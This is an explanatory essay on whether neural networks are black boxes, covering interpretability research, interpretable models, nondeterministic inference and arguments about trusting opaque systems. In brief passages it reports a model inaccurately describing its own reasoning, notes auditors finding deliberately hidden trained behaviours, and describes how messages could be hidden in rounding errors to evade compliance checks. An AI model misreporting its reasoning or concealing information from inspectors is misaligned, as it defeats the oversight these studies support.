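In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball agrees that researchers can measure everything inside a network with perfect precision, but doubts that these measurements will ever fully explain it. He compares networks to markets and living things, which also develop without a central plan. He expects researchers to find parts of networks that work but have no rational explanation, and warns that regulations demanding perfect explanations will look worse over time. He also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has suggested that most concepts in a network may be too rare for researchers to detect, a kind of "dark matter".

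In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the US president and then the UK Parliament that the black box problem had been solved. Its statement to Parliament said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for a book against building superhuman AI, records the reaction of researchers who study the insides of networks. Neel Nanda, who leads a team of these researchers at Google DeepMind, wrote that almost any machine learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false".

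Two measurements from 2023, both described in Cammarata's essay, support Nanda's view. At Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how understandable they were, and the median neuron scored 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The reference to open-source models also suggests that the firm had confused complexity with secrecy, since publishing a model removes only the secrecy. In 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, listed what the field still could not do.

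The opposite claim, that nobody can understand these systems, is also an exaggeration. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll calls it "the fallacy of inscrutability", and work published since 2025 makes it hard to defend.

### Tracing a single answer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what calculations a trained network performs. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that do a job together, and draw attribution graphs, which show how much each part contributed to one output.

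The XOR network is small enough that anyone can draw its graph. A unit's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. For the input (3, 0), h1 contributes 3 and h2 contributes −4, which add up to the output of −1.

Large language models have far too many units for this, and until recently most researchers believed that a typical unit mixes several unrelated concepts. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate many of the calculations inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The imitation had 30 million units, called features, with only a small number active at once. They named features by looking at the texts that activated them. For any prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each active feature fed into later ones, remove the weak connections, and draw the rest as a graph.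 They also had to include error terms for everything the imitation got wrong.

In their best-known example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A graph like this could match the answer by coincidence, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas features and switching on features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about the output, because it confirms a prediction about the effect of changing the model's internals.

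Another graph showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features computes an approximate sum, around 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Josh Batson, who worked on the project, told Fortune (2025) about cases where the model claimed to have run a calculation but the tracing methods revealed "no evidence at all" of one. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is therefore a post hoc explanation like any other, and it needs to be checked against the mechanism.

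The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph of a prompt a few dozen words long. The published examples come from the successful quarter, so they make the method look more reliable than it is.

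Some of the failures have known causes. When a language model processes a word, it draws on information from selected earlier words. The graphs treat that selection as fixed, so they don't show why the model drew on one name rather than another. The imitation is also imperfect. A fully substituted version of a smaller model that the same team studied chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. OpenAI researchers found a similar loss in 2024 when they passed some of GPT-4's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activity as named features. GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

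Explanations in terms of features have not always been useful in practice, either. In March 2025, Nanda's group at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting users' harmful intentions. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. It gives a yes or no but doesn't explain how the model works. After this result, the group made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

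### The claim that networks are "already clean"

In November 2026 the South African journalist Fanie van Rooyen reported a widely discussed claim that the black box is easier to open than people had feared. The article, *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, added that local experts considered the findings unverified. The original research is an October essay, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, and a technical paper that the same company, Goodfire, published four days after van Rooyen's article.

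Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for tangled neurons. A famous example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. Many neurons in language models grow in a similar way. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without an imperfect imitation.

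Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic experiments on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a "mixture of experts", which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each word, they kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen sub-networks and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

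They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A separate AI model used the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong responses with values simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions.
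- They used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word parts.

The last of these tests is the most impressive, because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to pass it. The 95% figure is less impressive, because a description like "responds to Colorado" only has to separate passages about Colorado from random passages, most of which are about unrelated subjects. Separating passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder.

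Other groups have found support for studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons can describe a circuit as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder can. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

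*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenged the earlier paper's figures on how many neurons matter, which all came from one model, by testing 23 open models on the same terms. The test removed neurons from each model until its loss, a measure of prediction error, had risen by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone reading one neuron description a second would need more than three days to cover one word in the largest model. The paper also found that Goodfire's model needs 12% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, if the count includes a sub-network that the original test had left alone.

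Loss is also an average, which matters for the dangers that worry Amodei. A neuron that is crucial in one passage out of a million hardly affects the loss, so the test could easily have set it to zero. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions fit strong responses better than weak ones, and they mention a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to something related to tornadoes. If a model had a rare harmful behaviour, it might depend on an exception like this.

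Other researchers were less enthusiastic than the headlines. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders also can't check whether the findings hold for the leading commercial models, because those models' designs are secret. This secrecy, Burrell's first kind of opacity, hinders research on the third.

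There are early signs of practical value. A companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden, whereas an auditor with only the outputs would have had to guess what to ask.

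Researchers can now say what many of a network's parts do and trace how it reached some of its answers, so the first premise is false if that counts as interpreting the network. If interpreting a network means accounting for everything it does, the premise is still true of large models, and no published work comes close to such an account. Whether partial understanding makes a model easier to predict is a separate question.

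### Using readable models instead

Rudin thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read. Her objection to post hoc explanations is partly logical. An explanation that always agreed with the original model could replace it. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected cannot tell whether the explanation of their case is wrong.

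Her best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced this one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
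4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check them without a lawyer or a computer. They also make it obvious that young men are at a disadvantage, so people can argue about whether that is fair.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age, income and missed payments. Breiman took the more usual view in 2001, when he gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. When the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in 2018 to explain black-box models of loan repayment, Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and found that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. Her general argument builds on Breiman's own observation that many different models can predict about equally well. When they do,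 she argues, a simple one is likely to be among them.

By this argument, a simple and accurate model is likely but not guaranteed to exist for any particular problem. Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert knowledge, and that companies have a financial reason to prefer a secret model that they can sell. But given her examples, the burden of proof for tabular data is on anyone who wants to use a neural network. A lender that refuses to try a readable model has little basis for claiming that an accurate model has to be opaque.

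In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues question whether supposedly interpretable models are easier to understand. They asked people to predict the outputs of models for two public policy problems and to identify the most important inputs. People sometimes understood the black-box models as well as the interpretable ones, and extra information about a model could confuse them. A caseworker may not be able to use a model that a statistician can read, as Zednik's account implies.

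Rudin's advice is hardest to follow for language, because nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. The nearest equivalent is to train a neural network that is easier to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with almost all of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections and the model works in simpler, more traceable steps. For one model, the task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. The researchers found a circuit of a few units that detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the text. The model could still do the task with everything else removed. However, making a model of a given size sparser also made it less capable, so the trade-off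 that Rudin disputes does appear for language. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers still could not explain large parts of what the models did.

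## Determinism, and why it does not guarantee predictability

Some people answer the argument from opacity by saying that a neural network is just arithmetic. Arithmetic always gives the same answer, they argue, so people can predict what a network will do even if they don't understand it.

The premise of this defence is nearly right. Once training ends, the weights stay the same, and the network is a fixed function, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. The XOR network will always give −1 for (3, 0). A language model is also a fixed function. Its input is a text, and its output is a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The function itself has no random step, but the procedure that produced the weights does, and so does the program that picks a token from the scores. Computers also round the arithmetic, and not always in the same way.

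### Random starts in training

Training usually starts with random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. For instance, training on the four rows of the XOR table could produce either of the two small networks, which give different outputs for the input (3, 0).

The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable, because many processors may add their results to the same total in whatever order they finish, and the order affects the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese language model, describes software that removes this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) shows two training runs with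 identical curves.

None of this affects someone who uses a finished model, because the random choices have already been made. It does affect a company that retrains its model every month, because it ran last month's tests on a different function.

### Sampling the next word

To turn a language model's scores into a choice, chatbot software first converts them into probabilities. If z1, z2 and so on are the scores, the probability of token i is:

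p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + …)

T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The sky is", and the network gives "blue" a score of 2, "clear" a score of 1 and "falling" a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "blue" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%.

| Temperature | "blue" | "clear" | "falling" |
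| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. The network's scores are the same in every row, so all of the randomness comes from the draw. An operator can make the draw repeatable by fixing its seed. The AI company Cohere offers its customers this option but warns in *predictable outputs* that updates to the model may invalidate a seed.

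At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Anthropic's *Method*, a page of documentation for programmers, warns that even at zero "the results will not be fully deterministic", although always taking the highest-scoring token should remove the randomness.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can affect the answer. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the computer rounds 0.1 + 10^20 to 10^20. Doing the subtraction first, as in 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20), gives 0.1.

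Smaller numbers have the same problem if the format keeps few digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240. This is close to real conditions, since BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits.

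A server changes the order of addition according to how busy it is. It processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor on the chip can compute one long sum from start to finish. When the batch is small, that would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different processors and adds up the subtotals. The same request might therefore get the equivalent of 1230 at a busy hour and 1240 at a quiet one.

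This usually doesn't change the text, because the highest-scoring token leads by more than the rounding error. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one is chosen. The model then continues from the chosen token, so the rest of the answer can also be different.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on the physicist's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

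Thinking Machines Lab found that processors running a language model rarely race one another to finish, though they can in training. Many engineers had blamed such races for this kind of variation. The researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. They then rewrote the main routines so that the order of addition for each request no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

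The difference at the 103rd token would have misled nobody, since Queens is part of New York City. On other tasks, such differences can change whether the answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, all at temperature zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the server's load changed the answer to 33, or 2.5%.

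### What it costs to remove the variation

The main programs for serving open models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes, but these can be slow. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a server in which one request for deterministic output slowed ten others in the same batch, cutting total throughput from 931 tokens per second to about 415. It proposes generating text at full speed, rechecking it in fixed-size blocks, and redoing whatever fails the check.

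Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but stop the software from choosing between them according to the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports minimal overhead for routines designed for that model, so the large slowdowns in the earlier tests were probably due more to unoptimised software than to determinism itself.

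The existing deterministic modes also do not always produce identical scores. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared every score bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. On one Llama model, three of the four deterministic configurations tested passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. Many of these mismatches would never change a word of the output. The researchers also built their own server and proved mathematically, under stated assumptions about the hardware and software, that it always gives the same request the same scores.

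*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic inference is harmful. Testing a model deterministically is certainly risky if its users will have sampling switched on, because a tester who sees one fixed answer to each question will miss an answer that one user in a hundred will get.

### Deterministic for whom

Xin and colleagues write the output of a served model as a function of everything that can affect it. Without one term for their own settings, it is:

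y = F(x, s, M, D, B)

Here x is the prompt, s the sampling seed, M the model, D the hardware and software, and B the state of the server, including other people's requests. The "just arithmetic" defence is true of F. But a user knows x and perhaps s, and cannot see B, so identical requests can appear to get different answers at random.

The list can be longer than an operator expects. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) tested a model that used software tools over several turns, sending requests one at a time to rule out batch effects. Switching on a cache, which let the server reuse saved intermediate results for text it had already processed, changed the model's course of action in 36.2% of episodes, and in 75.0% when the weights were compressed to four bits. With the cache off, none of 800 repeated episodes differed. According to *DiFR* (2025), other users' text can also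 influence which sub-networks process a token in mixture-of-experts models, which changes the calculation itself and not just its rounding.

Ashby advised recording more variables when a box responds inconsistently, and engineers did this when they added batch size and cache state to their records. Ashby also suggested giving up on single steps and looking at averages instead. That works here too, since Patodiya found that the cache changed the results of individual tasks without shifting the overall accuracy.

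### A known rule with unpredictable results

Prediction can fail even when an observer knows the whole rule and nothing is random. The logistic map, a standard example from the mathematics of chaos, starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). For example, 0.3 becomes 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84.

If the starting value is 0.3 but someone measures it as 0.3001, the prediction goes wrong like this:

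| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

On average the error doubles at each step. Since 0.0001 × 2^13 is about 0.8, an error of 0.0001 grows to roughly the size of the whole range in about 13 steps. Each extra decimal place of measurement precision delays this by only three or four steps. Rounding errors grow in the same way. The formulas 4x(1 − x) and 4x − 4x² are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds them differently, and after several dozen steps they give unrelated numbers.

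Language models are not chaotic in quite this way, because choosing a whole token removes most rounding errors, whereas the logistic map keeps and doubles them. When Gond and colleagues sent the same requests to a model under different loads, the answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token they usually diverged almost at once. To predict the full text of an answer, a person would have to predict which token the model chooses at every near-tie.

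Some predictions about the logistic map are still easy. Its value always stays in the range from 0 to 1, and for almost every starting point, it is below 0.1 about 20% of the time in the long run. We can therefore predict the value's limits and how often it will be low, even though knowing the starting value to four decimal places is not enough to predict the 30th value.

### Random events with predictable averages

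A random process can also be predictable in aggregate, as with the gambler's thousand coin tosses. The average of 10,000 rolls of a fair die will almost certainly lie between 3.45 and 3.55. Radioactive decay is random as far as physicists can tell, and no measurement of an atom reveals when it will decay. Yet out of a million atoms, between 498,500 and 501,500 will almost certainly remain after one half-life. Archaeologists rely on this regularity to date old wood.

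Sampling from a language model works the same way. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example would complete "The sky is" with "blue" about 6,650 times in 10,000. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, advises researchers who classify documents with these models to treat each output as a draw from a distribution, not a fixed measurement. A single run gives little information about how often the model returns each label, but many runs can give a good estimate.

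The average of many die rolls is dependable because the odds stay the same from one roll to the next. A model's error rate can change when people start asking it different questions, even if every answer is deterministic. Statistical testing is needed to judge how far a measured rate can be trusted. Making a system deterministic does not by itself make its error rate easier to predict, and the rate can still be predictable when the system includes a random draw.

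### When running the system is the only way to find out

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gives a different reason why known rules may not allow prediction. He argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to carry out every step. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. In the automaton called Rule 30, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, but a single black cell grows into a pattern that looks random.

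If Wolfram is right, nobody can find out the colour of a particular cell after a million steps without doing about as much work as running those steps. General statements about the pattern are still easy to prove. Black can spread by only one cell per step, so 100 steps after starting from a single black cell, every cell more than 100 places away must be white. Similarly, the XOR network's output rises to 1 as the sum of its inputs goes from 0 to 1 and falls from then on, which proves that it never exceeds 1 without anyone having to test the infinitely many possible inputs.

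Running a neural network also takes little computation, which is the strongest point in favour of the "just arithmetic" defence. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic model can find out exactly what it will do with an input by running it on that input first. This works only for inputs that someone has thought of or can obtain in advance. Pomerleau's steering network would presumably have turned the same way every time it received the same image of the bridge, but that regularity did not help Pomerleau predict the turn, because he had never shown it a bridge.

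### Replay and audit

Determinism is more useful for investigating an output after the event than for predicting it. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. If investigators have the model, the prompt, the seed and a record of the server's state, they can reproduce the answer exactly. This confirms that the record is genuine, which matters when logs become evidence. They can then delete one sentence of the prompt and see whether the dose changes. If the system's output varied from run to run, they would need many repetitions to tell the effect of the deletion from chance.

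Exact replay can also expose cheating. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers rival countries that have agreed to limit AI development and want to check each other's compliance. An inspector could rerun a sample of the declared calculations, but if the inspector has to accept approximate matches, the operator can hide messages or extra work in the rounding errors. Cankaya found that unmodified serving software gives exactly repeatable results once the hardware, software and batch size are known, except for some compressed models whose routines let results depend on the order in which processors finish. Only the batch size changes during use, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass.

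The inspector may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and used it to reproduce a small language model's full forward pass bit for bit. New serving software could instead use the arithmetic proposed in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which gives identical results on different types of chip.

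Vilhuber concludes that customers of a commercial service generally can't reproduce an output exactly, partly because companies update models without announcing it. The version of Anthropic's programming interface released in October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, including zero, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields* (2026), although customers could keep using the older version. For commercial services, an exact replay depends on whether the company has kept the old model and the server records and will let others use them.

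## Whether predicting a system requires understanding it

The second premise of the argument from opacity is that no one can predict a system that no one can interpret. If this is meant strictly, a single system that people predict well without understanding would refute it.

| | People can predict it | People cannot predict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People understand it** | What the XOR network will output for any input | Which squares each group will occupy in Schelling's model of segregation |
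| **People do not understand it** | How lithium will affect a large group of patients | Whether a new drug for Alzheimer's disease will work |

People understand Schelling's model of segregation but can't predict its outcome in detail. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, describes how the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin needs to move. Anyone can quickly learn the rule and predict that the board will end up segregated, but nobody can tell which squares each kind will occupy without working through the moves. Like the logistic map, the model shows that understanding a system doesn't guarantee being able to predict it. The premise that prediction requires understanding could still be true.

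Doctors can predict a drug's effects without understanding how it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium since 1949 to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder, though researchers are still unsure why it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could predict that it would help most people with a headache long before 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it relieves pain.

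The premise doesn't mention groups or individuals, and it would be false even if it covered only single outputs. Someone defending it could object that these predictions are about groups, and that nobody can say whether lithium will help a particular patient. But Ashby's table predicted each successive output of a box whose contents were unknown. Professional chick sexers are another example. They sort day-old chicks by sex with few mistakes, though they often struggle to describe the difference they see. A hatchery can check their work a few weeks later, when the males are obvious, and then rely on their sorting of the next batch.

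The strict premise is therefore false. The more useful question is how far a good record can take the place of understanding.

### Accuracy before explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in medicine by pointing out how much of medicine is already opaque. Since the time of the ancient Greeks, people have expected experts to explain their recommendations. Structural engineers can, because they know what determines whether a bridge will stand, but doctors often can't, and treatments based on mistaken explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them, but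 stopped early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the control group.

London concludes that when causal knowledge is this poor, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible theory. If a hospital chooses a readable model that misses more tumours, some patients will die as a result, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". London would still restrict even an accurate program to the tasks it had been tested on, just as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. The tests would preferably be trials against current practice, with further checks as practice changed.

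*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of both sides, reports critics' objection that doctors can expect a drug trial's results to hold elsewhere, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. People's bodies are fairly similar across hospitals, but scanners, record-keeping and referral habits differ. London's scheme can deal with this by requiring tests at each hospital, but each approval would then cover only that hospital for a limited time, much less than a drug's approval covers.

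Hatherley and colleagues object in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer readable systems even when black boxes are more accurate. Patients don't benefit from an accurate program that their doctors ignore, so designers have good reason to care about readability. But this doesn't affect London's argument about what counts as evidence that a program works.

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, also writing in 2019, identified three situations in which a black box is worth using. The first is when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one, as in advertising. If showing an advert costs a penny and each sale earns five pounds, the system pays for itself as long as more than one advert in 500 leads to a sale. The second is when a black box gives the best results available, as when software helps radiologists detect cancers. The third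 is when its results can give researchers something to investigate. For example, networks could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, using a difference that no eye specialist had noticed, and researchers then tried to find out what it was.

Holm's first two situations are risky because the calculation depends on how the system will perform in future. If only one advert in 1,000 leads to a sale next month, the advertiser loses money. In medicine, an unexpected run of errors could outweigh years of small improvements. Holm acknowledges this, warning that a brittle model may have blind spots that lead to "spectacularly bad decisions". Her third situation is safer because the researchers check the idea themselves instead of relying on the network.

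### Reliability without transparency

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that people can be justified in believing a black box's output without following its calculations. On this view, called "computational reliabilism", they are justified if the program is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and they give four kinds of evidence that such a program is reliable. Developers can compare its solutions with known ones and its results with experimental data. They can vary the model's assumptions to see whether a result depends on one convenient simplification. They can look at where people have used similar programs and whether those uses succeeded. And they can ask experts, in this case oncologists, to judge the results.

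Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations are a good basis for trust. Suppose one program classifies moles as harmless or cancerous, and a second program explains its decisions in terms of each mole's size, shape and colour. A doctor has to trust that the second program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is also too complicated to follow, the doctor is still trusting an opaque program. The saliency maps that stayed much the same after researchers scrambled a network's weights show that an explanation can fail to describe the program correctly. But the argument works only against separate explanations, and not against models that people can read directly, such as Rudin's four rules for predicting arrests.

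Even a reliable prediction does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors accept the prediction and try to be safe, but they act differently. One gives antibiotics immediately because the infection could kill, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

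In their commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed an apparent inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma say that reliabilism does not require transparency, but they also write that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Their critics' more important objection is that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, a cancer program has learned to treat doubtful scans as serious if the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still diagnoses serious cancer.

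Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 doubtful scans from the area showed serious cancer while the factory was open, but only 20 do after it closes. A program that calls all 100 serious would go from 30 false alarms to 80 without any change in its weights. The hospital might not notice for a long time, because surgeons would remove the tumours and nobody would find out which ones would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment. The program's good record would worsen the problem by giving doctors a reason to trust it.

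Véliz and colleagues contrast such programs with aspirin, whose mechanism stays the same. But even with a constant mechanism, a drug or a program can stop working because the world around it changes. Penicillin attacks bacteria the same way it did in the 1940s, yet many bacteria have become resistant to it. Because researchers know how penicillin works, they know where to look when it fails, and could develop related drugs that resistant bacteria don't break down.

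### The comparison with human minds

Another defence of opaque systems is that people are opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge's reasons for refusing bail don't describe what happened in the judge's brain, and they may be a sincere story made up afterwards about a decision strongly influenced by tiredness or prejudice. Courts accept such reasons without asking about neurons. Zerilli and colleagues therefore think that software should give similar reasons, stating what counted for and against a decision, and that nobody should demand a full account of its internal workings.

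In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and software are equally opaque, but denies that this makes them equally acceptable. According to Hill, human opacity is "stable and uniform across humans". People's brains evolved slowly under similar conditions, and long experience has taught us roughly what they do. AI systems, by contrast, have varied designs, data and goals, and change quickly. Hill argues that human racism, though bad, follows familiar patterns, while software could discriminate in new ways that nobody is looking for.

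Hill's objection is about prediction. A judge may not know why a sentence was harsh, but we can be confident that a few altered pixels in a scanned document didn't cause it. We can't assume that about a neural network. However, Hill underestimates one way in which software is more uniform than people. If 1,000 courts use copies of the same model, what testers learn about one copy applies to all of them, whereas studying one judge reveals little about another. This advantage lasts only until the developer releases a new version, and the same uniformity means that every copy makes the same mistakes.

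Everyday explanations can also lack the detail needed to prevent another failure. Before a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. One could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that this "belief" depended on a single sensor, which was faulty.

### Two networks that pass the same tests

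These objections support a weaker version of the premise, that predictions made without understanding fail when conditions change. We can check this exactly with the two small networks from the beginning.

Network A: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2
Network B: y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

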